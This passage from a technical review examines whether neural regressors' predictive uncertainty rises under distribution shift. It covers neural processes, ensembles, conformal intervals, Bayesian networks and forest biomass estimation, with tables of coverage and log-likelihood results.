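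In the main run, the midpoint t₀ is 20 observations and τ is 10. By the formula, the new function has a weight of 12% at the start, 27% after 10 observations, 73% after 30 and 95% after about 49, so the stream has no stable period before the change. Other runs kept t₀ at 20 and varied τ, including values small enough to make the change almost instant.

The two kernels belong to the same family but have different random settings. Some networks were trained on squared-exponential kernels with length scales from 0.25 to 1, and others on a mixture of five kernel types. In both cases, every training function stayed fixed, the context set had at most 64 points, and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Each result is an average over 4,096 simulated tasks.

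### The dip and the recovery

Mortimer and colleagues report the log-likelihood, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. It fell temporarily for all the transformer models during the transition, and slightly more sharply for the incremental models than for the standard transformer. Mortimer and colleagues attribute this difference to the incremental models' fixed stored context, which the old regime still dominates.

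All the transformer models then recovered as readings from the new function arrived. On the mixture of kernels, incTNP-Seq, the densely trained incremental version, eventually overtook the standard transformer. The conditional neural process adapted quickly but remained much weaker, because it tends to underfit. When the transition was slower, performance dipped less and the models began to recover before the new function had reached 95% of the weight.

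Mortimer and colleagues suggest that the models can detect a sufficiently gradual change and adapt as it happens. "Detect" may be too strong, because the standard transformer treats its context as a set, and nothing in its training or inputs indicates which readings are recent. Its forecasts could improve simply because readings from after the change come to outnumber earlier ones. That takes only a few dozen readings here but would take far more after a long record.

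The new function also came from the same family as the training functions, so only the switch was new. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, argue that existing networks of this type depend heavily on their training prior and have limited robustness under distribution shift. The recovery doesn't contradict them, because the network's training had covered this type of function. The network might not recover so well if the new rules were unlike anything in training.

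### What a dip in log-likelihood can mean

For a normal predictive distribution, the log-likelihood of one outcome is

−0.92 − ln σ − ½ (error / σ)².

Suppose a forecaster has an error of 1 and a predicted σ of 1 before the rules change. The table shows some possible outcomes after the change.

| Situation | Error | σ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 1 | −1.4 |
| The error triples and σ does not react | 3 | 1 | −5.4 |
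| The error triples and σ triples with it | 3 | 3 | −2.5 |
| The error grows by 79% and σ does not react | 1.79 | 1 | −2.5 |
| The error stays the same and σ widens needlessly | 1 | 4.85 | −2.5 |

A good warning makes the dip shallower but doesn't remove it, because a wide forecast gives less probability to any particular outcome. A fall from −1.4 to −2.5 could mean a perfect warning, no warning or a false alarm. The incremental models' slightly sharper fall is just as ambiguous, because they may have made larger errors than the standard transformer, or similar errors with a smaller σ.

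Extremely deep dips in log-likelihood would be easier to interpret. On unchanging squared-exponential tasks, the standard transformer's average log-likelihood was 0.43, which a calibrated forecaster with a constant σ of 0.16 would also get. If the function then jumped to an independent one and neither the forecaster's mean nor its σ reacted, the average would fall to about −38. If the forecaster immediately returned to the prior, with a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, the average would fall only to −1.4. A curve that stayed near −2 right after a jump would therefore rule out a complete failure to react in all tasks, but not in some of them. If a tenth of the tasks scored −38 and the rest were unaffected, the average would be about −3.4.

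The depth of the dip also depends on how wide σ was before the change. The conditional neural process had an average log-likelihood of 0.20 on the same tasks, equivalent to a constant σ of 0.20. If it did not react to the same jump, its log-likelihood would fall to about −24, a dip roughly a third shallower than the standard transformer's. A forecaster with a wide σ can therefore look more robust to change than a sharper one, even if its σ never moves.

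### When a warning could have come

When the rule changes abruptly, none of these networks could have warned of the first bad forecast, for the same reason as at the flooded meadow. They receive x and y but not t, and the inputs cover the same range before and after the change, so the first new input gives no sign that the rule is different.

A warning before the first miss would need some sign that the change is coming. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) tests a method that tries to anticipate foreseeable shifts, and reports coverage consistently close to the intended 90% on long simulated series. In the valley, such a sign could come from a farmer's irrigation schedule but not from the temperature readings.

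σ might increase after the first few misses. Two readings at inputs 0.2 apart typically differ by 0.24 if the length scale is 1, but by 0.75 if it is 0.25. Large differences between neighbouring readings might therefore lead the network to predict as if the length scale were short, which makes forecasts between readings more uncertain. But if two readings at almost the same input differ by 1, no length scale in the squared-exponential training tasks explains the difference, because the noise in those tasks was always small. The training loss puts almost no constraint on σ in that case.

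### Measurements that would decide the question

The obvious step is to plot the average σ and the root mean squared error separately, but published tests often show only one of them. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (2023), for example, trains a small network on a one-input function that changes abruptly every 200 examples, and plots a rolling root mean squared error. This shows when forecasts get worse, but not how uncertain the model was. Adding the log-likelihood would not always reveal whether σ is too small or too large. With a root mean squared error of 3 and an average log-likelihood of −3.0, a constant σ could be 1.7, much too small, or 7.4, much too large.

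The plot of σ also needs a control. σ normally shrinks as readings accumulate, so even a σ that stops shrinking may be reacting to the change. The simulation could run every task twice with the same inputs and random noise, once with the change and once without. The difference in σ between the two runs would show how σ reacts to the change and when.

Coverage should be measured at each step, and 4,096 tasks are enough for that. Even with a single forecast per task, chance would shift the measured coverage of a 90% interval by only about half a percentage point. A test on a few long streams has to average over time instead. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) does this for methods that set interval widths from past errors, and plots coverage and mean width over rolling windows of 500 observations, which are long enough that a short failure can be averaged away.

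The same simulations also show that relying on a combined score is risky. Among at least three versions of the proposed method, the one that selects a single expert had the narrowest intervals under both gradual and abrupt shifts. It also had the best score on a measure that combines interval width with a penalty for misses, even though its coverage was the lowest.

σ can also move in the right direction without moving far enough. In a test on real data from nuclear fusion experiments, *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (2025) found that stated uncertainty rose as conditions drifted away from the training data. Calibration error nevertheless grew from about 3% to about 22%, because the model had become overconfident. A plot of σ alone would have looked like a success.

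*probly* (2026), which presents software for uncertainty estimation, sets up a comparison of different kinds of shift for a classifier on simulated loan applications. In some streams only the mix of applicants changes, and in others the approval rule changes. At every step the classifier makes a prediction, and the software records the prediction's total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty before the classifier learns the outcome. A further test using the same design with neural processes and a numerical outcome would show whether σ reacts to a new rule or only to unfamiliar inputs.

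Using σ as a warning also requires a rule for when to raise an alarm. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* passes uncertainty estimates from classifiers to ADWIN, a detector that looks for a change in the average of a sequence. In the change-surface simulation, one could set the detector to raise few alarms on unchanged streams, then count how many changes it finds and how many readings it needs to find them. An operator deciding whether to trust σ would learn more from those two numbers than from the log-likelihood.

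### From filling gaps to forecasting

In the temperature test by Mortimer and colleagues, networks trained to fill gaps had to forecast. Each training task covered 48 hours divided into eight time slots, with context readings and targets scattered across all eight. In the forecasting test, the context readings came from the first seven slots and the targets from the last. A good σ should be larger in the forecasting test, because the networks had only readings from before the target time, while the training tasks usually had readings from both before and after it.

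The standard transformer's average log-likelihood fell from −1.703 for filling gaps to −2.571 for forecasting. If σ were constant within each test, this drop could come from a calibrated forecaster whose errors and σ both grew by a factor of 2.4, or from a forecaster whose σ stayed the same while its errors grew by a factor of only 1.65.

incTNP-Seq scored 0.690 higher than the standard transformer at forecasting. That is the gain a calibrated forecaster would get from halving its errors. But if the standard transformer's errors were 1.9 times its σ, it could gain just as much by widening σ, without improving a single point forecast. When the models instead predicted the targets one at a time, each prediction feeding into the next, the lead shrank to 0.061.

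Part of the 0.690 may also come from a closer match between training and test. Mortimer and colleagues ordered the context readings by time, so incTNP-Seq, unlike the standard transformer, was already trained on something close to forecasting. If so, the result suggests including forecasts in the training tasks for the valley, and it is weaker evidence that the network can handle a shift absent from its training.

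Halving the period to 24 hours made little difference. With targets predicted one at a time, the standard transformer's forecasting log-likelihood was −1.811, compared with −1.749 over 48 hours, and incTNP-Seq's lead grew to 0.154.

### Streams far longer than any in training

For tabular data, the networks were trained on simulated datasets with between 10 and 1,024 context points. Mortimer and colleagues fed them streams of more than 30,000 points and measured the log-likelihood on a fixed set of targets. It generally improved as the streams grew, on both simulated datasets and four real ones, and the researchers saw no deterioration beyond 1,024 points. incTNP-Seq matched or beat the standard transformer.

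This is good evidence that a long context does not by itself make the forecaster fail. It provides little evidence about shifts within a stream, because the rows arrived in random order, which spread any change over time in the original data evenly across the stream. Mortimer and colleagues also limited all normalized values to between −5 and 5, so the networks never received the most extreme values at full size.

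*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) offers an explanation for why some networks cope with long contexts. It shows that attention layers can compute a Gaussian process's mean and variance by successive approximation. Each layer performs one step, so more layers bring the result closer to the exact answer. A longer context makes the calculation harder, so the same number of layers leaves a larger error. In the paper's simulations, networks with normalized attention remained stable on contexts longer than those in training, while networks without it failed. Mortimer and colleagues' models normalize their attention weights, which fits this pattern.

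A network that is stable in long contexts may still give a poor σ where data are sparse. Kang and colleagues compared a pretrained network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The two gave similar means and similar 5% and 95% quantiles, except in areas with no nearby observations, where an operator most needs σ to be right.

### How far a simulation can go

In a simulation, researchers control the change, so they can show that it caused the forecaster's reaction. They can also repeat a rare event thousands of times and compare a network with the correct model, as Mortimer and colleagues did by plotting the log-likelihood under the true process. One clear failure is enough to disprove a claim that σ always provides a warning.

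A success is harder to generalize. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) separates a pretrained network's errors into those caused by its simulated training tasks, by imperfect learning of those tasks, and by too little context. On tasks or context sizes outside the training range, the network can do worse or better than the best explanation its training tasks allow. Only a test can show which happens, and the result applies to the kind of shift tested.

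The change-surface streams cover a narrow range of shifts. The whole function changes at once, while the input distribution and the noise stay constant. In the valley, the flooding affects one station out of twelve, a failing sensor becomes noisier, and December brings new inputs along with new patterns. Mortimer and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and say that more work is needed on how fast the models adapt, how task difficulty affects this, and what happens in much longer streams. A simulation could vary all of these conditions, but we need the valley's own records to learn how often each kind of change occurs there and how large it usually is.

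## Neural regressors on deliberately shifted test data

A third source of evidence, besides simulated streams and the valley's own records, comes from training a network on one part of a real dataset and testing it on another part that differs in a known way, such as images from a different hospital. The network is never given the test outcomes, so any rise in σ is an advance warning and not a reaction to earlier errors. In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues tested common uncertainty methods for neural regression this way and found that intervals that contained 90% of outcomes on ordinary data contained as few as 50% after a shift.

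### How each method sets the width of its intervals

An ordinary regression network outputs one number per input. The most direct way to get an uncertainty from it is to add a second output, so that it gives both μ(x) and σ(x). Training minimizes the log score, as it does for a neural process, so the network learns to output a larger σ for gusty afternoons than for still ones. But the loss contains only training inputs. The valley's network was trained on summer data and has no errors to learn from at −12 °C, so σ(x) there is whatever the fitted function happens to give.

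Quantile regression trains the network to output the two ends of the interval directly. For the upper end of a 90% interval, the loss is 0.95 times the distance between the outcome and that end when the outcome lies above it, and 0.05 times the distance when the outcome lies below it. The average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the upper end. The lower end uses the same loss with the weights swapped. This method doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, so an interval can extend further on the cold side than on the warm side. But both ends are extrapolations at unfamiliar inputs, just as σ(x) is.

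An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If network i outputs μᵢ and σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the M means, the variance of the combined forecast is

σ² = (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)² + (1/M) Σ σᵢ².

The first term is the disagreement among the networks, and the second is the average of the variances they output. Suppose five networks forecast −3, −4, −5, −6 and −7 °C for a December night, each with σᵢ = 1 °C. The disagreement term is 2, so the combined σ is 1.7 °C, and an outcome of −7.5 °C falls inside the 90% interval. If the forecasts are instead −4.8, −4.9, −5.0, −5.1 and −5.2 °C, σ is only 1.01 °C and the same outcome falls outside. Disagreement therefore signals an error only if the networks extrapolate differently. Networks with the same design and training data may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

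Split conformal prediction works with any network, including one that outputs a single number. The operator holds out some data, measures the size of the network's errors on them, and takes the 90% quantile Q of those errors. Every interval is then μ(x) ± Q, where μ(x) is the network's prediction. If Q is 1.6 °C on summer data, the interval is 3.2 °C wide in both July and December. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage if new data are exchangeable with the held-out data, meaning that swapping the two would not change any probabilities. A shift breaks this assumption, and the width stays the same unless the operator keeps updating Q as outcomes arrive.

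Another approach leaves the interval unchanged and separately scores how unfamiliar the input is. Before its final output, a network converts each input into a list of numbers called features. One method fits a probability density, usually a mixture of normal distributions, to the features of the training data and treats inputs with low density as unfamiliar. Another measures the distance from the new features to their nearest neighbours in the training set. Both scores can miss an unfamiliar input if the features do not capture what is unusual about it. For example, if air pressure never helped to predict temperature in summer, two inputs that differ only in pressure may have almost the same features.

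### Coverage before and after the shift

Gustafsson and colleagues used 12 image datasets with numerical outcomes. Six contain real images. The other six contain synthetic images, and the network has to either count cells or estimate the angle of a chair. In the "tails" versions of these synthetic datasets, the training data lack the highest and lowest outcomes, and in the "gap" versions they lack the middle ones. All networks have the same standard architecture, and the ensembles have five members.

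Before testing, every method was adjusted on unshifted validation images by moving both ends of every interval by the same amount, so that exactly 90% of outcomes fell inside the intervals. A failure on the test data is therefore not due to poor initial calibration. The table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals on the test data, in percent.

| Test data | Conformal | Quantile regression | Variance output | Ensemble, disagreement only | Ensemble with variance outputs |
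|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells, tails missing in training | 55 | 52 | 54 | 50 | 59 |
| Cells, middle missing in training | 64 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 71 |
| Chairs, no shift | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Chairs, tails missing in training | 62 | 66 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| Chairs, middle missing in training | 66 | 70 | 69 | 75 | 73 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87 | 82 | 84 | 87 | 87 |
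| Heart volume, other phase of the heartbeat | 60 | 71 | 73 | 71 | 80 |
| Brain tumours, new patients | 89 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Skin lesions, Austria to Australia | 71 | 72 | 80 | 74 | 82 |
| Cell nuclei, new hospital | 84 | 68 | 59 | 81 | 55 |
| Buildings, two US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 76 | 70 | 77 | 81 |

All five methods are almost exactly calibrated without a shift but overconfident on every dataset with one. The overconfidence is only slight for the brain tumours, where the test patients are a random sample from the same collection. Gustafsson and colleagues also varied the severity of the synthetic shifts and found that coverage fell step by step as the test range moved away from the training range. They got similar results with 80% and 95% intervals.

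For the synthetic shifts, overall coverage understates how badly the intervals failed outside the training range. The cell networks trained on images with 51 to 150 cells and were tested on images with 1 to 200. If the test counts are evenly spread, half of the test images are within the training range. Coverage of 90% on that half would contribute 45 percentage points, so the ensemble with variance outputs, which covered 59% of outcomes overall, would have covered only about 27% on the other half. For the chairs with missing tails, the same calculation gives the ensemble about 5% coverage outside the training range.

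No method has the best coverage on every dataset. The ensemble with variance outputs has the highest coverage on heart volume, skin lesions and buildings but the lowest on cell nuclei, where the fixed conformal width does best. The damage a shift will do is also hard to predict from its description. Gustafsson and colleagues also tested the building networks on Vienna and a county in Washington State. They expected both to be more similar to the American training cities than rural Austria is, but found no clear trend in coverage.

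These results come from one network design and 64 by 64 pixel images. Gustafsson and colleagues leave open whether more powerful networks would do better, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current models. The results do show that good calibration on unshifted data is no evidence of good calibration after a shift.

### Whether σ rose

Low coverage shows that the intervals were too narrow, but not whether they widened after the shift. The selective prediction tests partly show whether they did. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of predictions on unshifted validation images were withheld. If σ rises after a shift, considerably more than 5% of predictions on test images should be withheld.

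The table shows this for networks with a variance output, using either σ or the feature density as the measure of uncertainty. The last two columns compare coverage on all images with coverage on those the density filter accepts.

| Test data | Flagged by σ | Flagged by feature density | Coverage, all images | Coverage after density filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 4% | 5% | 90% | 91% |
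| Cells, tails missing | 31% | 46% | 54% | 89% |
| Cells, middle missing | 3% | 51% | 66% | 89% |
| Chairs, tails missing | 8% | 34% | 62% | 90% |
| Chairs, middle missing | 2% | 35% | 69% | 91% |
| Heart volume | 31% | 29% | 73% | 75% |
| Skin lesions | 22% | 15% | 80% | 82% |
| Cell nuclei | 0.1% | 9% | 59% | 60% |
| Buildings | 29% | 35% | 70% | 77% |

On several datasets σ gave no warning. When the middle of the range was missing from training, σ flagged fewer images than it did on unshifted data, probably because the network interpolated between the small σ values it had learned on either side. On cell nuclei, σ exceeded the threshold on one image in a thousand, while four in ten outcomes fell outside their intervals. σ must have been lower at the new hospital than at the old ones, at least in its upper range. This may explain why the conformal intervals did best there, since their width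 is fixed and doesn't shrink when σ does.

Disagreement within an ensemble was a somewhat better signal than σ from a single network on the image datasets with a gap in the middle. It flagged 23% of the chair images and 9% of the cell images, while σ flagged 2% and 3%.

On the heart images, both σ and the disagreement within the ensemble rose. But withholding the 31% of predictions with the most disagreement lowered the ensemble's coverage from 80% to 76%. The disagreement had made the withheld intervals wide, so they contained about 87% of their outcomes. The remaining errors were mostly on images where the networks agreed. An operator who discards only the widest intervals may therefore be discarding those most likely to contain the outcome.

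### Why the density filter worked only on synthetic images

On the cells with missing tails, the density filter kept predictions for 54% of inputs and raised coverage from 54% to 89%. On the heart images, it kept predictions for 71% of inputs, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. Coverage among the withheld predictions works out to about 14% for the cells and about 68% for the heart images. The filter therefore separated good intervals from bad ones well on the cells, but withheld good and bad predictions almost indiscriminately on the heart images.

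Gustafsson and colleagues do not claim to know the reason, but they suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs are familiar. They tried two and eight normal distributions in the mixture instead of four, and different numbers of neighbours for the distance score, but neither change had a clear effect.

Part of the difference is probably due to how the test sets were built. Half of the synthetic cell images were within the training range, where the intervals were already reliable. The filter only had to remove the other half, and it removed nearly nine tenths of it. In the heart data, every training image showed the heart at the end of a contraction and every test image showed it just before one, when the volume is larger. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would therefore have withheld nearly all the predictions. The valley's data stream in winter is more like the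 heart images. Every December input is unfamiliar in some respect, so removing the most unfamiliar third leaves the operator with forecasts that are still unreliable.

A more basic problem is that unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to large errors. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a classifier with a single input and a boundary between two classes. If the training data lie close to the boundary, the classifier can still classify distant inputs correctly. If the training data lie only at the extremes, it may fail in the middle, where the boundary has to be. A score based on distance from the training data alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Such a score was misleading on the building images, where withholding the 16% of images farthest from their nearest training neighbours lowered coverage from 70% to 65%.

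### Detecting a shift and finding the errors

An earlier benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared the accuracy and calibration of many methods under shift, but only for classification. Gustafsson and colleagues cite it as evidence that ensembles are hard to beat. A second earlier benchmark, *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), uses data from industrial services and includes a weather task that closely resembles the valley's. The model predicts air temperature from 123 meteorological measurements and forecasts. It trains on data from September to early April in tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted test data come from snowy and polar climates between May and July.

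The models are ensembles of ten boosted decision trees, not neural networks, but each outputs a mean and a variance, so the decomposition above applies. Their root mean squared error rose from 1.5 °C on unshifted data to 2.4 °C on shifted data. Malinin and colleagues measured how often a shifted example had a higher uncertainty than an unshifted one, where 50% is chance. The disagreement term was higher for the shifted example 78% of the time, and the total variance 66% of the time. The total variance was slightly better, however, at identifying predictions with large errors.

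The two results are compatible because large errors come from both noisy and unfamiliar weather, and the total variance includes both. An operator should therefore record the two terms separately. A rise in disagreement suggests that conditions have changed, while a rise in the average output variance suggests that the weather has become harder to predict.

Malinin and colleagues did not report interval coverage, but Lakara and colleagues measured ENCE on the same weather task. ENCE is the average across bins of the gap between σ and the actual error, divided by σ. A bin where σ is too large contributes at most 1, so a value above 1 means the model was overconfident in at least one bin. The ensemble's ENCE was 1.08, so its errors in at least one bin were more than twice σ. For the single model, ENCE was 3.55, so errors in at least one bin were more than 4.5 times σ.

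Disagreement does not always detect a shift. In another task from the same collection, neural networks trained on driving in Moscow predicted the paths of vehicles in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including in rain and snow. Their uncertainty scores distinguished the new conditions from the old ones at a rate of 51% to 53%, barely better than chance. Malinin and colleagues suspect that vehicle paths are so uncertain everywhere that the additional uncertainty from a new city is hard to detect.

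### Inputs that never varied in training

A Bayesian neural network seems to be a more principled ensemble. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. It then averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Many settings should fit the training data equally well but disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so the uncertainty should rise on those inputs.

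Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* why Bayesian networks can perform badly on shifted data. Their Bayesian network classified 44% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 69% for a network trained in the usual way, although it had been more than five percentage points better on clean photographs. The sampling method was unusually accurate and took hours on eight processors even for small networks, so a crude approximation does not explain the poor result.

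An input that never varies during training illustrates the cause. Suppose the valley's forecaster receives readings from a snow gauge that stayed at zero throughout the training period. The network multiplies each reading by a weight w, and zero times any weight is zero, so the training data contain no information about w and its posterior is identical to its prior. When snow falls in December, the Bayesian network multiplies a nonzero reading by weights drawn at random from the prior.

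In a linear model, the random weights would cancel out on average, so the forecast would stay the same and σ would rise, as the operator wants. Izmailov and colleagues point out that Gaussian process regression is largely safe from the problem for this reason. But neural networks commonly use units that replace negative values with zero. If the gauge reads 3 in standardized units and w has a standard normal prior, the average of max(0, 3w) is 1.2, not 0. The snow therefore adds 1.2 to the unit's average output, although nothing in the data supports this. The spread also rises, from 0 to about 1.75, so a warning may accompany the error. Izmailov and colleagues' main results are for accuracy, not calibration, so they don't show how well σ would match the errors.

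The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, even if no single input stays at zero. For example, if two sensors at station 7 always agreed in summer, the difference between their readings was always zero. The training data then contain no information about how the network should respond when one sensor fails and they disagree. In images, random noise breaks many such regularities, and noise was among the corruptions that harmed the Bayesian networks most.

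Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Because w has no effect on the training error, the penalty pushes it to zero, and the snow gauge then has no effect on the network's forecast. The same is true of an ensemble of such networks, and Izmailov and colleagues give this as the reason ensembles remain accurate in these conditions. But if w is zero in every member, the snow reading can't make the members disagree, so it can't raise σ. Without the penalty, w would keep its random initial value in each member. The members could then disagree because of the snow reading, but their forecasts would also be less accurate.

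Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that makes weights small in directions where the training data hardly vary. This prior made Bayesian networks much more accurate under shift and often competitive with ensembles. It presumably also weakens the warning that predictive uncertainty gives, since it works by making the network less sensitive to whatever is new in the inputs.

### A prior that depends on the new input

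Slavutsky and Blei try to make a Bayesian network more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs by changing the prior each time a new input arrives. In the usual Bayesian calculation, the forecast for a new input x\* is

p(y\* | x\*, data) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, θ) p(θ | data) dθ,

where θ stands for the weights. The posterior p(θ | data) is the same for every x\*, however strange. Slavutsky and Blei replace the prior p(θ) with one that depends on the training inputs and on x\*, so the posterior depends on x\* too. The new prior is proportional to exp(E), with

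E(θ) = ∫ [Σ log p(y | xᵢ, θ) + log p(y | x\*, θ)] dy.

The integral runs over all possible outcomes and doesn't use the observed ones. For a yes-or-no outcome such as frost, it is a sum of two terms. If the weights θ imply a frost probability of ρ at x\*, the last term multiplies their prior probability by ρ(1 − ρ). This factor is 0.25 when ρ is 50% but about 0.01 when ρ is 99%, so the prior favours weights that don't make extreme predictions at x\*.

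Suppose two settings of the weights make identical predictions on all the training data, but at x\* the first gives a 50% chance of frost and the second gives 99%. If the two settings are equally probable, the combined forecast is about 75%. The new prior makes the first setting about 25 times as probable as the second, which lowers the forecast to 52%. At a familiar input the prior has much less effect, because thousands of training outcomes can outweigh a factor of 25. Uncertainty therefore increases mainly where the training data do not determine the prediction, which is more useful than a fixed measure of distance.

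The mechanism is less convincing for a numerical outcome. Slavutsky and Blei compute the last term by averaging over a range of possible outcomes, using a normal distribution with variance fixed at 1. If f is the network's prediction at x\* and m is the middle of the range, this average is −½(f − m)² plus a constant. It is highest when the prediction is in the middle of the range, and it does not directly reward a wider distribution. If the operator had chosen the range from summer temperatures, the prior would pull the December forecasts toward summer values.

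The exact posterior would take far too long to compute for each new input, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to approximate it. Their method, which they call VIDS, makes a forecast in three steps:

1. A network trained in advance converts the training inputs and x\* into features, and the method averages the features of the training inputs.
2. The second network takes this average and the features of x\*, and outputs a mean and a variance for each weight in the final layer.
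3. The method draws several sets of final-layer weights. The spread of their predictions contributes to the uncertainty of the forecast.

This is similar to the encoding and averaging in a neural process. Only the final layer is uncertain, so if the features from the first step contain no information about the snow gauge, it can't affect the later steps.

The second network also needs examples of shifted data to learn from, and usually there are none. Slavutsky and Blei create substitutes by drawing many small random samples from the training data. A small sample often differs by chance from the full training set, and they treat these differences as simulated shifts. A penalty discourages solutions that do well on some samples and badly on others. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will come close to the true test distribution, provided that every kind of input in the test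 distribution also appears in the training data.

That condition is restrictive, and the number of samples matters too. If 20% of the valley's training hours were frosty, a random sample of 20 hours would have about a 0.26% chance of being at least half frosty. In the simulated tests, the method drew 30 samples at each of 30 training steps, so about two of the 900 samples would be at least half frosty. If no training hour was colder than 0 °C, no sample would contain one. The proof can be extended to data with new kinds of input only by excluding those inputs, which are the ones for which the valley most needs a warning.

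Slavutsky and Blei first tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, y equals x plus noise with a standard deviation of x/10. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and the test inputs between 0 and 1, so half of the test range is outside what the proof covers. The second is a binary classification problem with no training inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. They compared VIDS with three methods that account for distance from the training data. DUE and SNGP attach a Gaussian process to a network, and DUL uses the density of the inputs.

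| Method | Root mean squared error, first problem | Accuracy, second problem | Calibration error, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 90.0% | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.081 | 90.0% | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 84.4% | 0.099 |

Even a forecaster that knew the true line would have an error of 0.058 on the first problem because of the noise, so VIDS is close to the lowest achievable error. Slavutsky and Blei report that it was also the only method whose σ grew with x in the right way, but they show this in plots and don't report coverage. SNGP's error is larger than the 0.29 from always predicting 0.5, which suggests that its settings did not suit the task. DUL is a more informative comparison, and VIDS's advantage over it is modest.

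On real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six classification tests, which used blurred or low-contrast photographs and pictures of faces. It also had the lowest or nearly the lowest error in three regression tests, on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. These tests measured only prediction quality, so they don't show whether σ rose with the errors. They also didn't include an ordinary ensemble.

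The real shifts were also relatively mild. In the classification tests, one kind of image made up 90% of the training data and 10% of the test data, and the other kind made up the rest. The regression tests used a similar imbalance between two clusters of data. The training data in these tests therefore always included a few examples of the new conditions, whereas the valley's training data end in September and include no winter.

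## Field measurements with gaps and sudden disturbance

Field data contain gaps and changes that no researcher arranged, as when an instrument shuts down for a year or a forest disappears between two measurements. Young and Keshav tested an attentive neural process under such conditions by using it to estimate forest biomass, the mass of vegetation above ground, for a year withheld from training. They concluded that its uncertainty stayed well calibrated even where forest had disappeared. Their figures support this for two of three regions, but do not show that σ rises when a forest changes.

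### A missing year of laser measurements

The biomass data come from GEDI, a NASA laser instrument on the International Space Station. Each shot measures a spot about 25 metres across, and neighbouring tracks can be 600 metres apart. GEDI collected no data for 13 months from March 2023, so anyone who needs a continuous record has to fill gaps in both space and time.

Young and Keshav trained the model on shots from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 2021. The three regions were Guaviare in Colombia, where clearing is advancing into tropical forest; Ucayali in Peru, which has dense Amazon rainforest; and dry woodland in Queensland, Australia. The model's inputs were the place, the date and a numerical summary of satellite images. They divided each region into tiles about 11 km wide and kept a buffer between training and test tiles. The context set contained no shots from 2021.

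They compared the model with two methods based on decision trees. A quantile random forest takes its intervals from the training outcomes that its trees group with the new input. For XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, they used two separate models, one for the 16th percentile and one for the 84th. The table shows averages over ten random splits. The stated coverage is 68% within one σ and 95% within two, and the last column should be 1.

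| Region | Method | Coverage, one σ | Coverage, two σ | Standard deviation of standardized residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaviare | Neural process | 77.2% | 92.9% | 1.19 |
| Guaviare | Quantile random forest | 74.8% | 89.8% | 1.32 |
| Guaviare | XGBoost | 70.6% | 88.1% | 5.67 |
| Queensland | Neural process | 70.5% | 93.9% | 1.01 |
| Queensland | Quantile random forest | 68.5% | 92.8% | 1.08 |
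| Queensland | XGBoost | 63.8% | 92.9% | 1.32 |
| Ucayali | Neural process | 80.0% | 95.6% | 0.92 |
| Ucayali | Quantile random forest | 74.9% | 92.7% | 1.15 |
| Ucayali | XGBoost | 67.2% | 90.6% | 1.34 |

The neural process has the residual deviation closest to 1 in every region, and its two-σ coverage is also the closest to the stated level. But at one σ, the quantile random forest's coverage is closer in all three regions. The neural process's one-σ intervals are too wide, especially in the two tropical regions.

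In Guaviare its one-σ intervals are too wide and its two-σ intervals too narrow, so no single rescaling of σ could correct both. This suggests heavy tails, with most errors small for the stated σ but a few very large. If the residuals were normal with a standard deviation of 1.19σ, about 60% would fall within one σ and 91% within two, compared with the actual 77% and 93%.

In Guaviare, XGBoost's coverage is 71% at one σ, so its deviation of 5.67 comes from a few extreme residuals. One prediction in a thousand with an error of 175σ would be enough to produce it if the others had a deviation of 1.3. The likely cause is that the two percentile models sometimes give almost the same value, which makes σ nearly zero. An operator should worry about such predictions, but the deviation is a poor guide to the typical interval.

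### Tiles that lost forest

Young and Keshav then grouped the tiles by how far biomass in 2021 fell below its average in the other four years. They called a tile stable if the shortfall was less than 10%, moderate if it was 10% to 30%, and disturbed if it was more than 30%. The table gives the neural process's root mean squared error on the logarithmic scale used in training, where an error of 0.2 is a factor of about 2.9. A negative residual mean means the model overestimated biomass.

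| Region | Disturbance | Error | Residual mean | Residual deviation | Deviation, quantile random forest | Deviation, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaviare | Stable | 0.207 | −0.04 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 5.34 |
| Guaviare | Moderate | 0.170 | −0.09 | 1.03 | 1.20 | 10.12 |
| Guaviare | Disturbed | 0.172 | −0.19 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 13.03 |
| Queensland | Stable | 0.112 | −0.12 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
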